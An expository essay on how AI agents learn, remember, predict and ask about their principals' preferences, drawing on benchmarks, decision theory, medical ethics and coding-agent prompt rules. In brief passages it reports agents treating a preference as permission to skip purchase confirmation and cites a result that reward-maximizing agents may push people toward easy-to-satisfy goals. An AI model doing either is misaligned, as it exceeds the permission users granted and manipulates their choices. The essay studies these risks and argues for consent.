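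*Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models* (Handa, Gal and colleagues, 2024) combines a language model with the older mathematics. In its system, OPEN, GPT-4 lists ten features that might matter to a reader, such as whether an article discusses science. A statistical model tracks how much weight the reader might give each feature and chooses the comparison with the highest information gain. GPT-4 then turns the comparison into a question, with two made-up articles as examples. Tests with about 40 people per method compared OPEN with GPT-4 choosing the questions and making the predictions by itself. OPEN was better at predicting which of two *New York Times* articles a person would prefer.

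Handa and colleagues also asked people to rank the ten features by importance, but the rankings predicted their choices poorly. A ranking doesn't show how much of one feature someone would give up for another. If a person truthfully says that price matters more to them than walking, the agent still won't know whether they would pay 45 dollars to save 20 minutes.

OPEN could learn only from comparisons, although GPT-4's open-ended questions had also drawn out useful information. *GUIDE* (Tiwari, Jabarian and colleagues, 2026) extends OPEN to learn also from free text and from rules the user states. With simulated investors, GUIDE recommended better portfolios than OPEN early in the conversation, but mixing question types made its later recommendations less stable. Because GUIDE chooses questions by information gain, it may also ask how the user ranks portfolios it would never recommend.

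Without such methods, language models have often been bad at asking users what they prefer. *PrefDisco* (2025) tested 21 models with simulated users. In 29 per cent of the combinations of model and task, the model's answers fitted the user's preferences worse after it had asked about them than if it had given every user the same answer. The models could ask questions over five turns but averaged about one and a half questions.

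### Remembering the answer

An agent can write down what the principal says and look it up later. If the traveller says that 45 dollars is a fair price for a shorter walk, the fact that they said so is now a fact about the world, and the agent can retrieve it as easily as a fare rule. But the record doesn't show whether the traveller still thinks so.

Storing answers makes questions more valuable. In an example from Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning What to Ask for Tomorrow*, asking which seat someone prefers costs 0.15, and knowing the answer improves each flight booking by 0.05. An agent that considers only the current booking will never ask, because it would lose 0.10 each time. But over four flights the answer is worth 0.20, more than the question costs. If C is the cost of asking about a preference, including the risk of disclosing it, and g_k is the expected gain from knowing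 it on future task *k*, then

value of asking = Σ g_k − C

where the sum runs over the future tasks. If every gain is the same, asking is worthwhile once the expected number of uses exceeds C/g, which is three in this example.

Wang and colleagues built an agent that estimates this value. A small language model, Qwen3-8B, suggests up to ten unknown preferences and forecasts how often each kind of task will come up. The agent then tries out sample tasks to see how much each preference would improve its choices, multiplies by the forecast and subtracts the cost. It asks the most cost-effective questions first, within a budget. The researchers tested it on 180 invented users with 27 attributes each, whose tasks ranged from booking flights to buying gifts. Net utility in this table is the total usefulness of the agent's choices over ten tasks, less the cost of asking and disclosure:

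| Which preferences the agent asks about | Questions | Net utility |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 6.289 |
| All of them | 13.5 | 4.918 |
| Those a language model thinks most worth knowing | 11.3 | 5.631 |
| Those worth asking about for the current task | 2.0 | 6.664 |
| Those worth asking about for future tasks | 3.7 | 6.755 |
| The best ones, given the answers and all future tasks | 2.1 | 7.058 |

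Considering future tasks when deciding what to ask helped only slightly over ten tasks, and the advantage of 0.09 was not quite statistically significant. It grew to 0.175 over twenty tasks. By then, about a third of the preferences that the agent could and should ask about were worth asking about only because it could reuse the answers. The agent that considered only the current task learned 5 per cent of these preferences, and the agent that also considered future tasks learned 80 per cent.

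The forward-looking agent asked too often. It asked in 80 per cent of cases, while the ideal agent, which knew the answers and the future, asked in only 45 per cent and did better. Over ten tasks, 39 per cent of the forward-looking agent's questions were useless. Its forecasts didn't help, since it did just as well when it assumed that every kind of task was equally likely.

The ideal agent also never needed to ask about these preferences before a task called for them. An agent booking a hotel therefore doesn't have to ask about aeroplane seats. It can wait until the first flight, as long as it takes later flights into account when deciding whether to ask.

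### When the record is out of date

Real people change their minds, unlike Wang and colleagues' simulated users. *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) followed 160 people for 13 weeks. Participants described a new experience they were planning, listed six preferences it might affect, and rated them on a seven-point scale before and after the experience. In 17.5 per cent of 470 cases, between two and five of the six ratings moved by at least three points. Preferences in general are probably more stable, since participants picked these six because they might change. Some of the movement may also be noise in the ratings.

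The benchmark built on this study tests whether models notice such changes. In one example, a user who likes Socratic discussion becomes a chief executive and starts to prefer direct advice, without saying so. She then asks whether it is better to be respected or liked. The model has about six months of conversation history and must choose which of five replies she would now prefer. Claude Opus 4.5 did best of the 25 models, answering 52.8 per cent correctly. When models were wrong, they picked the reply that fitted the outdated preference more often than chance would predict. The scores are low partly because the researchers left out questions that any of five models could answer without the conversation history.

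Two of the newest models were no more accurate when they saw only the relevant conversations, but a single sentence stating the change raised their accuracy by 11 to 22 percentage points. A promotion is a reason to doubt an old record, but it doesn't reveal what the person wants now, so an agent that notices a promotion should consider asking again.

Preferences can also fade without any single event causing it. *PersonaMem-v3* (2026) tracks 1,554 interests in records of real users' activity and finds that 13 per cent faded and 8 per cent grew. In its test of short-term preferences that had expired, GPT-5.5 still used them 25.7 per cent of the time, even with the best form of memory.

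How an agent keeps its records affects how well it tracks the principal's current preferences. *VitaBench 2.0* describes a user who stops liking spicy food and pork but still wants restaurants rated at least 4.3 and delivery within 30 minutes. One agent kept an up-to-date summary, crossing out the old tastes and keeping the two requirements. Another searched its records for text similar to the current request, which brought back old tastes and missed requirements that the request didn't mention.

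When a user withdraws a preference, marking it as withdrawn is better than deleting it. In a case from *HabitusMem* (2026), the agent does this so that it can recognise the same preference in different words and avoid acting on it. An agent that had deleted the preference would not recognise it.

### When the record is current but doesn't apply

A principal may still hold a preference that shouldn't be applied in a particular situation. *PairPref* (2026) tests this by changing only the situation while keeping the preference and the request the same. The eight models tested often still applied the preference when they should have set it aside.

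People can also have preferences about how often an agent should ask. *Why Bother Me Again?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) simulates four users over four months, each with 14 preferences, including how much the agent explains and when it acts without checking. For 18 of the 56 preferences, the user wanted one thing at work and another in private life. Three memory systems that searched past conversations made agents no better at choosing the right behaviour than they were with no memory. Keeping notes in files helped, but agents then applied preferences in the wrong setting.

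This kind of mistake can gradually give an agent more power than anyone meant it to have. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) describes how a preference for fast checkout can come to be treated as permission to skip confirmation before a purchase. The user wanted fewer steps, but may never have agreed to let the agent spend money without checking. An agent should therefore record what someone has permitted, and the limits they set, separately from what they like.

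### Predicting the answer

An agent with no record of its principal's preferences can still make an informed guess, because one preference often predicts another. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (Bose, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes CAPE, a system that learns these patterns from other people's complete profiles. For example, someone who dislikes a conversational tone probably wants formal definitions. CAPE asks a new user five questions and predicts the rest of their preferences from the answers.

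The researchers used simulated users and scored each method from 0, for an answer that ignored the user's preferences, to 100, for one written with full knowledge of them. CAPE scored between 77 and 87 on four sets of problems. Giving everyone what the average person wanted, without asking anything, scored between 72 and 82, so CAPE's five questions added only four to six points. A language model trained by reinforcement learning to ask questions scored between 55 and 76, and one that was only prompted to ask them scored between 18 and 31, so knowing what most people want helped more than asking poorly chosen questions.

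Predicting what one particular person wants is harder, even for people who know them well. *The Accuracy of Surrogate Decision Makers* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2006) combined 16 studies of surrogates, who make medical decisions for patients and are usually close relatives. The patients said which treatments they would want in imaginary situations, and the surrogates tried to predict their answers. The surrogates were right 68 per cent of the time. They did no better if the patient had chosen them or had discussed treatment with them beforehand.

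Language models can predict a person's answers fairly well if they have enough information about that person. For *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), Park, Zou and colleagues recorded two-hour interviews with 1,052 Americans. They gave a language model each transcript and had it predict how that person would answer the General Social Survey, a long-running questionnaire about attitudes and behaviour. The model matched about 69 per cent of people's answers. When the same people retook the survey two weeks later, they repeated about 81 per cent of their answers. The often-quoted figure of 85 per cent is the first percentage divided by the second, not the share of answers the model got right.

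A broader test in 2025, *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins Reveals Strengths, Weaknesses and Opportunities for Further Improvement*, was less encouraging. Peng, Gui and colleagues compared people's answers with those of language models that had detailed information about them, using 19 new studies and 164 outcomes. The correlation between a person's answers and their model's averaged only about 0.2. The detailed information helped predict how people differed from one another, but did little to improve predictions of their exact answers. Newer models may do better, but a good score on one questionnaire doesn't guarantee good predictions elsewhere.

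An agent with high average accuracy can also be consistently wrong about some people. If 90 per cent of travellers want the cheaper hotel, an agent that always predicts the cheaper hotel is right 90 per cent of the time but always wrong about the other 10 per cent, who gain the most from being asked.

### May an accurate prediction replace the question?

Medical ethicists have argued about how to learn the preferences of patients who can no longer speak for themselves. Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a "patient preference predictor", a program that would use the preferences of similar people to estimate what an unconscious patient would want. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) proposes training a language model on material such as the patient's own writing and earlier treatment decisions.

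The argument for such a program is that using it could respect patients' wishes more often than relying on relatives does. Nobody can ask the patient, and relatives are wrong about a third of the time and often find the responsibility distressing. If a program is more accurate, more patients will get the treatment they would have chosen.

Critics reply that accuracy isn't enough. Nathaniel Sharadin (2018), in *Patient Preference Predictors and the Problem of Naked Statistical Evidence*, compares the original proposal to deciding a court case on statistics alone. Many people think it would be wrong to find someone liable only because most people in their position were guilty. Similarly, what most people of a patient's age and sex want may seem the wrong kind of reason for choosing that patient's treatment. Jakob Mainz (2023) adds that some patients may not want an algorithm to predict their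 preferences, even correctly.

Earp and colleagues' version partly answers Sharadin, because it relies on the patient's own values and reasons. It doesn't fully answer Mainz, since a patient may object to a personal model as much as to a general one, or more. One solution would be to ask people, while they can still decide, whether they want anyone to use such a model.

The argument for prediction is weaker when the person can answer. For an unconscious patient, the alternative to the program's prediction is a relative's guess. An AI agent's principal can usually read a message, so the agent can get the principal's own answer instead. That answer is imperfect evidence, as the repeated survey and the email addresses show, and sometimes the principal hasn't formed a preference yet. A good prediction might occasionally be better evidence of what someone will be happy with than their own answer.

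But an answer can give permission as well as information. If a man is certain that his neighbour would lend him her car, and drives off in it without asking, he has still taken it without permission. Her "yes" would have told him nothing new, but it would have entitled him to take the car. Similarly, an agent that can perfectly predict its principal's "yes" would learn nothing by asking, but the "yes" would still give it the principal's consent.

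An agent has reason to ask its principal even when it can predict the answer well. Its predictions are never certain, and the principal has no easy way to check them. An agent that is 99 per cent accurate will still make about ten unwanted purchases in every thousand, and if it never asks, its principal can't stop any of them beforehand. People also have an interest in making their own decisions, including decisions that others could have foreseen. Most people would mind if a friend accepted a marriage proposal for them, even if the friend was right about the answer. Someone might object that consent matters only because it protects people from getting what they don't want, so asking wastes their time when the answer is certain. This objection has some force for small matters.

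Whether an agent can act on a prediction instead of asking therefore depends on what it already has permission to do. If a traveller has asked an agent to book a flight, choosing a seat is part of the job, and the agent can rely on a good prediction that they want the aisle. But if the agent doesn't have permission to pay a 90-dollar fee, predicting that the traveller would agree to the fee doesn't give it permission. The traveller can give permission in advance, for example by telling the agent to spend up to 100 dollars on any change it thinks they would want. The agent can then act on its predictions within that limit, because the traveller has actually agreed to the arrangement and the agent isn't just predicting that they would.

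The difference is clearest when the answer contradicts the prediction. Suppose the agent expects the traveller to be glad of the two o'clock flight, but when it asks about the fee, the traveller says no. The prediction may be right, and the traveller may regret the decision all afternoon. The agent can mention the four-hour wait in case they overlooked it, but if they still say no, it has no permission to pay the fee.

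## Can every choice be sorted into facts and preferences?

The flight change was easy to sort into facts and preferences. The agent looked up the fare rules, and the traveller decided whether four hours were worth 90 dollars. Many choices are harder to sort because a single question can be about both at once, the same behaviour can come from different beliefs and desires, and people often haven't worked out what they want.

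### Splitting a mixed question

Suppose an agent that looks after a small company's server has to decide whether the server is secure enough. The answer depends on how likely a breach is, which the agent can estimate better than the owner, and on how much risk the owner is willing to take, which the agent can't learn by scanning the server. The owner would have to guess the probability of a breach if the agent referred the whole question to them, and the agent would have to guess the owner's tolerance for risk if it answered alone.

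The agent does better to split the question. Suppose it estimates that there is a 2 per cent chance of a serious breach in the next year, that a breach would cost about 300,000 dollars, and that a monitoring service would cut the chance to 0.5 per cent for 6,000 dollars a year. It can give the owner those figures and ask whether the reduction is worth 6,000 dollars, which the owner can answer without knowing anything about servers. The service would prevent only 4,500 dollars of losses a year on average, so an owner who cares about averages will say no, but one whom the loss would bankrupt might sensibly say yes.

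Sometimes the company has already decided the owner's part. If its security policy allows a yearly risk of at most 1 per cent, the agent can conclude from the policy that 2 per cent is too high, though it may still need permission to spend the money.

*Making Better Use of Scientific Knowledge* (Hammond, Harvey and Hastie, 1992) argues that failing to separate facts from values wastes knowledge and causes unnecessary disputes in public policy. But the separation is never perfect, because an agent reporting a risk still decides what counts as a serious breach and which period to quote. A risk of 2 per cent a year is about 18 per cent over ten years, which sounds much worse, so the agent should probably give both figures.

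Doctors have long dealt with questions that mix facts and preferences. Some treatments have such clear benefits that nearly every suitable patient should get them. The Dartmouth Atlas, a project that studies variation in American health care, gives the example of beta-blockers, a type of heart drug, after a heart attack. By contrast, Wennberg (2005) writes in *Variation in Use of Medicare Services Among Regions* that the options in "preference-sensitive care" involve trade-offs that "should be based on the patient's own values". A surgeon can estimate how often a prostate operation harms a man's sex life, but the patient has to decide whether relief from his symptoms is worth that risk.

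Doctors often misjudge their patients' preferences. Mulley, Trimble and Elwyn (2012), in *Stop the silent misdiagnosis*, report that doctors believed 71 per cent of breast cancer patients considered keeping the breast a top priority, while only 7 per cent of patients said so. Doctors also believed that 96 per cent of patients considering chemotherapy gave top priority to living as long as possible, while 59 per cent of those patients said so.

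These mistakes are hard to notice. In an example from Mulley and colleagues, a 78-year-old woman with breast cancer and heart failure accepts her doctor's advice to have a mastectomy. She later learns that a friend chose hormone therapy instead, expecting to die of something else before the cancer troubled her, and bitterly regrets the operation. No one at the hospital finds out about the mistake, because the diagnosis was right and the surgery went well. An agent's principal might likewise never learn that another option existed.

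Patients make mistakes about the facts that the doctor should supply. In one American study, nearly 90 per cent of patients having a procedure to widen their heart arteries believed it would reduce their risk of a heart attack, although the evidence showed that it wouldn't. Their consent told the doctor little about what they valued, because it rested on a false belief. Better-informed patients often choose differently. In a Toronto trial for patients with stable angina, a decision aid, which sets out the options and their risks, reduced the share who preferred surgery from 75 to 58 per cent. But information isn't always enough. In a British randomised trial of women with abnormal menstrual bleeding, 48 per cent had surgery after the usual care, and the same share had it after receiving information about their options. Among women who also had an interview to clarify what they wanted, 38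 per cent had surgery.

The trials are better evidence than the surveys, though Mulley and Elwyn had financial ties to organisations that make decision aids. The results support giving people the facts before asking what they prefer, and helping them work out what matters to them.

The method that Mulley and colleagues recommend for doctors would also suit an agent. The doctor avoids asking "What would I do?", makes a provisional guess from what similar patients have wanted, and then explains the options and watches how this patient reacts. If the patient asks for a recommendation, the doctor checks what matters most to them before giving one. If an owner tells the agent "You're the expert, you decide", the agent could likewise reply, "If a 300,000-dollar loss would close the company, I'd buy the monitoring. Would it?"

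### When behaviour fits more than one explanation

An agent can't always avoid such questions by watching what people do. Suppose two people are deciding whether to take an umbrella on a walk. One thinks there is a 0.2 chance of rain and would lose 10 units of utility by getting wet. The other thinks the chance is 0.4 and would lose 5. Without an umbrella, each has an expected loss of 2 units, so both will leave it at home if carrying it is a bigger nuisance than that. Someone watching them can't tell which of them minds getting wet more, or which thinks rain is more likely.

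Watching more choices doesn't necessarily help. Suppose the probabilities P and utilities U explain everything someone does. Now pick any other probabilities P′ that give some chance to every state that P does, and rescale the utilities to match:

U′(a, s) = U(a, s) · P(s) / P′(s)

When P′(s) multiplies U′(a, s), it cancels, so

Σ P′(s) · U′(a, s) = Σ P(s) · U(a, s)

Every action has the same expected utility as before, and the new beliefs and desires predict exactly the same choices. For the two walkers, the rescaling works like this:

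| | First walker | Second walker |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of rain | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Getting wet | −10 | −5 |
| Carrying an umbrella in the rain | −4 | −2 |
| Carrying an umbrella when it is dry | −4 | −5.33 |
| Expected utility without an umbrella | −2 | −2 |
| Expected utility with an umbrella | −4 | −4 |

The second walker understandably finds an umbrella more annoying on a dry day than on a wet one. Decision theorists call this state-dependent utility, because the value of an outcome depends on the state of the world when it happens.

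Savage's theory avoids the problem by assuming that an outcome is worth the same in every state. A theorist can then let someone choose between 20 dollars if it rains and a lottery ticket for the same prize, and vary the ticket's chance of winning until they have no preference. If that chance is 0.2, they think the chance of rain is 0.2. But a person who puts the chance of rain at 0.4 and values money less on wet days could give the same answer. Savage's assumption rules this person out, but people's choices can't confirm the assumption, as Baccelli (2019) explains in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*.

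The difference between the walkers matters when the agent knows something they don't. Suppose a forecast puts the chance of rain at 0.6, and both accept it. The first walker now expects to lose 6 without an umbrella and 4 with one, so they should take it. The second expects to lose 3 without one and about 3.3 with one, so they should still leave it. An agent that mistakes the first walker's belief for a preference won't mention the forecast. If it mistakes the second walker's preference for ignorance, it will keep repeating the forecast to someone who has already heard it and doesn't care.

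The obvious solution is to ask people how likely they think rain is. Economists have often avoided this because they wanted to derive beliefs from choices alone, but an AI agent doesn't have that methodological reason to avoid asking. Baccelli discusses other solutions, such as studying people who can influence the event, or using theories of choice that depart from expected utility. Both can sometimes identify a person's beliefs, but only with further assumptions.

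The problem gets worse when people don't choose rationally. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, model a person as a reward function, which represents what the person wants, and a "planner", which turns those wants into behaviour and includes all the person's biases. They show that for any reward function and any behaviour, some planner connects the two. A traveller who always books the early flight may like early flights and be good at getting them. The bookings fit equally well with a traveller who hates early flights but always fails to avoid them, or one who wants nothing and books from habit.

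Choosing the simplest explanation is not a reliable way to find the right one. Armstrong and Mindermann show that, in any reasonable programming language, absurd explanations like these are among the shortest to write down. Reversing both the wants and the planner gives an explanation about as simple as the original. An accurate account of a real person would probably be much longer, since it would have to include details such as how strongly an irrelevant number affects what they will pay for chocolate.

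Their poker example is less absurd. Alice has a very strong hand, but Bob has been betting confidently and could have a better one. She calls instead of folding. She may want to win money and think, from the odds, that her hand is better. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want to flatter him by letting him win, and think, from his confidence, that his hand is better. Her wants in the two cases are exact opposites. Watching Alice play when she knows Bob's cards would help, but the observer would still have to make assumptions about how she turns her wants into actions.

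Armstrong and Mindermann call these "normative assumptions". People make them constantly, for instance when they assume that a friend who orders coffee wants coffee. Armstrong and Mindermann's proof shows only that agents can't learn preferences from behaviour alone. The line between facts and preferences, like the line between the two types of uncertainty, depends partly on what the modeller assumes.

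Asking the principal doesn't strictly get around the proof, because an answer is also behaviour, and someone could in theory always say the opposite of what they believe. But an agent that asks needs to assume only that people usually try to answer truthfully, which is much safer than assuming a complete theory of how they make decisions. An agent can also ask about the belief and the preference separately. If a principal declines travel insurance, the agent can ask, "Is that because you're unlikely to cancel, or because you don't mind losing the fare?"

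### Preferences that form during the conversation

A truthful answer helps only if the person has a preference to report. In *The Construction of Preference* (1995), the psychologist Paul Slovic argues that people often construct their preferences while answering, and that the way they are asked can affect which preferences they form.

Slovic describes an experiment in which gamblers at a Las Vegas casino chose between two bets, each worth 9 chips on average. The safer bet gave them an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1 in 12 chance of losing 24. The long shot gave them a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10 in 12 chance of losing 5. They chose each bet about equally often. But when the experimenters asked for the lowest price they would sell each bet for, 87 per cent of those who had chosen the safer bet put a higher price on the long shot. Slovic suggests that people naming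 a price start from the amount they could win and don't adjust it enough for the odds.

The gap was even larger for a pair of road-safety programmes. Asked to choose between them, 67 per cent of people picked the programme that saved more lives at a higher cost per life. Other groups saw the same programmes with one figure missing and filled it in to make the two equally attractive. Judging by their answers, only 4 per cent would have picked the programme that saved more lives. People seem to give more weight to the most important consideration when they choose than when they fill in a missing figure. An agent booking a hotel might therefore get conflicting answers by asking whether a traveller would pay 45 dollars more for a shorter walk and asking how much the shorter walk is worth.

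Some economists suspected the experiments were flawed and tried to eliminate the reversals. Better incentives and clearer instructions didn't work, but markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency eventually did. Slovic applies his argument mainly to choices that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, such as jobs, homes and surgery, so someone who flies every week probably knows which seat they like.

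Two benchmarks from 2026 test whether agents can help people who don't yet know what they want. In *ACCORD*, language models play users in 100 shopping tasks and 100 travel tasks. A shopper looking for running shoes may never have heard of carbon-fibre plates, and may realise they want them only when the agent mentions a shoe that has them. General questions don't reveal this preference, because the simulated user mentions it only after the agent brings up the feature. The benchmark also includes preferences that the user has but hasn't stated, some of them flexible. Other preferences can't be satisfied by anything on offer, so the agent must negotiate an alternative.

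These are the average scores of five models with the standard ReAct prompt, from lowest to highest, where 1 means that the agent fully satisfied every preference of that kind:

| Kind of preference | Shopping | Travel |
|---|---|---|
| Unstated and firm | 0.71–0.80 | 0.66–0.88 |
| Unstated but flexible | 0.87–0.93 | 0.78–0.95 |
| Impossible to satisfy as first stated | 0.61–0.82 | 0.42–0.61 |
| Formed only after the agent mentions something | 0.09–0.23 | 0.38–0.66 |

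In the shopping tasks, the agents nearly always missed the preferences they had to prompt the user for, though the 100 tasks included only about 35 of these. They did better in the travel tasks, probably because each booking had about 14 options instead of more than a million products. For three of the five models, impossible preferences were at least as hard as prompted ones in the travel tasks.

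Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest rate of satisfying every preference in a task, at 29.1 per cent in the shopping tasks. It did this with a version of the prompt that told it to consider before each step whether it was unsure what the user wanted. This prompt generally made little difference, and it harmed weaker models. With it, DeepSeek-V3.2 fell from completing every travel task to 57 per cent of them, because it kept asking questions until it ran out of turns.

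*Beyond expert users* (Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin, 2026) uses a distinction from economics between three kinds of product feature to examine what help people need. People can state a preference about a "search" feature, such as price, when asked. They need examples to judge an "experience" feature, and an explanation to judge a "credence" feature, such as whether a fabric is viscose or lyocell.

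The researchers asked 25 people about ten features of a sweater. Participants could answer, ask for examples or ask for an explanation. Everyone needed help with at least one feature, but the features differed from person to person. Participants stated a preference 85 per cent of the time after seeing examples, and 75 per cent of the time after an explanation. But the researchers counted any preference participants wrote down, and didn't test whether it lasted or whether different examples would have produced a different one.

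They then built a benchmark with 100 simulated users each for clothes, films and books. Each user is based on a real customer, and the agent must find the last item that customer bought or rated highly. It has up to five turns of conversation before it recommends five items. The user picks one based only on the features they have learned to care about. Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded 94.3 per cent of the time when it had all the preferences from the start, but only 27.6 per cent when it had to talk to the user. GPT-5.2 succeeded 57.0 per cent of the time with users who could answer any question, and 27.7 per cent with users who sometimes needed examples or explanations. The best score in any category was 56 per cent, by GPT-5.2 for clothes.

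The agents relied heavily on questions. GPT-5.2 typically asked nine, and it used a fifth of its questions to have users confirm what they had already clearly said. None of the five models volunteered explanations. They showed examples, but often described only the features users had already mentioned. When Saracay and colleagues replaced GPT-4.1-mini's descriptions with complete ones, its success rate rose from 36 to 46 per cent.

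Some of the difficulty is artificial. The researchers assumed that customers needed an explanation of any feature that was rare in their past purchases. As a result, none of the simulated readers could name a favourite author until the agent explained something about authors, though most people don't choose books that way. The simulated users also never forget a feature or tire of reading about one, so complete descriptions may work less well with real shoppers. Even so, results on both benchmarks suggest that an agent can ask many questions without telling people what they need to know to answer them.

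### Helping people decide without steering them

Despite these results, preferences are still not facts that the agent can find for itself, because two reasonable runners could see the same shoe, hear the same explanation and want different things. But an agent that helps a runner form a preference can also influence it, for example by praising carbon plates before mentioning their price. Doctors face a similar risk, and Mulley and colleagues warn them against assuming that the right treatment is the one they specialise in. An agent that doesn't mention the plates also influences the choice, because a runner who doesn't know about them can't choose them.

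Armstrong and Mindermann suggest that an agent overrides someone's preferences if it puts them in a situation where their own behaviour serves those preferences badly. This would distinguish manipulating people, as a misleading advertisement does, from informing them. They also show that an agent trying to maximize someone's reward may gain by pushing them towards goals that are easy to satisfy.

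The definition compares what people do with what they already want, so it can't be used on a runner who had no opinion about carbon plates until the agent mentioned them. It also lacks a neutral starting point, since an agent that merely fails to make someone perfectly rational counts as overriding their preferences. The two benchmarks can't measure steering either, because they fix each simulated user's eventual preferences in advance. An agent can reveal those preferences but can't change them.

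If no way of asking is neutral, the agent should at least make its influence easy to see and resist. Slovic quotes an earlier paper of his, which recommends that people who survey the public's values work as architects, "not as archaeologists", and openly help respondents build a view they can defend. He also discusses the philosopher Douglas MacLean, who argues that doctors should help patients form preferences consciously without dominating them, though MacLean offers no simple rules for doing so.

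An agent can still explain the drawbacks of carbon plates as well as the benefits, show the runner a good shoe without them, and disclose whether anyone earns a commission on the sale. It can also check her answer by asking in a different way. Suppose she picks a shoe with plates that costs $80 more than an otherwise identical shoe without them, but says plates are worth only $30 to her. The agent should point out the conflict and let her resolve it. If she still can't decide, the agent can suggest a pair she can return after trying them.

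## When in a task should an agent ask, and what if nobody answers?

An agent that knows what to ask its principal still has to decide when to ask. If it asks at the start, it may interrupt someone about a choice that never comes up. If it asks late, it may have worked for hours on a wrong guess, and the person who could correct it may be asleep. Companies that make coding agents, which write and change software for users, have had to settle these points in writing.

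### Written rules for coding agents

In Plan mode, OpenAI's coding agent Codex discusses a change with the user and writes a plan, but it may not alter any files. OpenAI's developers rewrote the instructions for this mode several times in January 2026. An early version had the agent search before it asked. *prompt (#9777)* replaced that with separate rules for two types of uncertainty, and OpenAI's *Improve plan mode prompt (#9968)* sets out those rules in full.

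The agent must search the likely files before it asks about "discoverable facts", such as where the code defines a setting. It may then ask only if it has found several plausible candidates, if it has found nothing and needs a missing identifier, or if the doubt turns out to be about what the product should do. When it asks, it must list the candidates and recommend one. No search can settle "preferences/tradeoffs", so the agent should ask about those early, offering two to four options and a recommended default.

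These rules come close to separating facts about the world from preferences, and they allow for private facts, such as an identifier that no search can find, which have to come from the user. OpenAI also tells the agent to ask "a lot" but never about trivia. Each question must make a material difference to the plan, confirm an assumption or choose between meaningful trade-offs, which is roughly the value-of-information rule without the numbers. OpenAI at first told the agent to send its questions in batches of, for example, four to ten, but dropped the batches in *plan prompt (#9975)*.

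Codex also has an Execute mode for tasks that the user has already specified well. In that mode, *Collaboration Style* instructs the agent to make reasonable assumptions instead of asking questions. A user who wants Codex to ask questions therefore has to start in Plan mode.

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, asks questions through a tool called AskUserQuestion. Anthropic's *Seeing like an agent* (2026) describes two earlier attempts. The developers first had the model attach questions to its plan, which confused the model because the answers might contradict the plan. Then they had it write questions in a fixed text format, which it followed unreliably. AskUserQuestion instead shows the user a few options and stops the agent until the user answers. In its developer documentation, Anthropic limits each use to four questions and keeps them separate from requests for permission to act,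 such as to delete a file.

Other companies set different limits on what an agent should ask. Google's *Plan mode is now available in Gemini CLI* suggests that its agent might ask the user where to find a hidden configuration file, whereas Codex would have to search for the file first. OpenClaw's *Ask user* tells that agent to reserve questions for decisions that "genuinely belong to the user". It rules out questions about anything the agent can derive from the request, the code or a sensible default, and tells the agent not to ask for confirmation of its own plan.

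### Looking first or asking first

"Explore first" and "ask early" can conflict when a task needs both. For the customer who wants a later flight, the agent needs to know what "later" means and whether there are any later flights. Suppose there is a 0.5 chance that there are none, a question costs 33 cents of the customer's time, and a search costs one cent. Asking first costs 34 cents in total, and half the time the question is about flights that don't exist. Searching first costs 17.5 cents on average, because the agent asks only if it finds a flight. With these odds, searching first saves half the cost of the question on average, whatever the search costs.

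Sometimes the answer makes the search unnecessary instead, for example if the customer replies that they would rather cancel the trip. Let *p* be the probability that the search removes the need for the question, and *q* the probability that the answer removes the need for the search. Then the expected costs are

search first: s + (1 − p)c

ask first: c + (1 − q)s

Searching first is cheaper if *pc* is greater than *qs*, or equivalently if

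p/s > q/c

When deciding whether to search or ask first, the agent should choose the step with the higher chance of making the other unnecessary, relative to its cost. For most agents, that is searching. In the flight example, searching first would be cheaper as long as a search cost less than 16.5 cents, even if the customer's answer always made the search pointless. Searching first also lets the agent ask a better question, because it can offer actual flights and name the fee.

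But asking first saves work when the agent can't search usefully until it knows what the user meant. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that spends 30 steps building a table for a quarterly report before it realises that the user meant fiscal quarters, not calendar ones. If the two readings are equally likely, an agent that builds the table before asking will take 45 steps on average, because half the time it has to start again. An agent that asks first takes 30. Building the wrong table doesn't show the agent that it is wrong, so the agent still has to ask.

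Even here, though, the agent should make one quick search before asking. If the company's financial year begins in January, its fiscal quarters match the calendar quarters and the agent doesn't need to ask. It therefore makes sense to start with work that takes little effort and is useful under every reading, and to ask just before the readings start to require different work. PROUR, which asks the user first whenever the readings disagree, suits the long report better than the quick flight search.

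### How fast an answer loses its value

Gulati and colleagues tested how much it matters when an agent receives missing information. They took 84 tasks from three benchmarks and removed something from the instructions: the goal, an input (such as which data to use), a constraint, or some background knowledge. The agents couldn't ask for the missing information, but the experimenters supplied it in a message such as "By the way, I should have mentioned…" after 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 per cent of the steps that the agent normally needed with complete instructions. Three models attempted tasks from all three benchmarks, and a fourth attempted tasks from one.

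They expected an answer to lose value as the agent commits itself. If V(0) is what an answer is worth at the start and C(t) is the share of the work up to step *t* that depends on the missing information, they put the value at step *t* at no more than

V(t) ≤ V(0) · (1 − C(t))

If an agent can't undo its work, and half the work so far rests on a guess about the goal, the right answer is worth at most half of what it was.

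The table shows the percentage of cases in which at least one of three attempts succeeded, for the two benchmarks that showed a clear effect. One benchmark consists of short tasks with software tools, and the other consists of code repairs.

| When the agent got the information | Tool tasks, goal missing | Tool tasks, input missing | Code repair, goal missing | Code repair, input missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
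| From the start | 80 | 57 | 83 | 83 |
| After 10% of the steps | 78 | 46 | 86 | 100 |
| After 30% | 50 | 36 | 81 | 92 |
| After 50% | 44 | 36 | 67 | 79 |
| After 70% | 39 | 32 | 81 | 79 |
| After 90% | 39 | 25 | 71 | 75 |
| Never | 40 | 33 | 46 | 63 |

In the tool tasks, learning the goal after 10 per cent of the steps was almost as good as knowing it from the start, and raised success by 38 points compared with never learning it. Learning it after 30 per cent of the steps raised success by only 10 points. These tasks took 6 to 20 steps, so in a ten-step task the gain shrank between the first step and the third. An agent that is unsure of a short task's goal should evidently ask almost at once.

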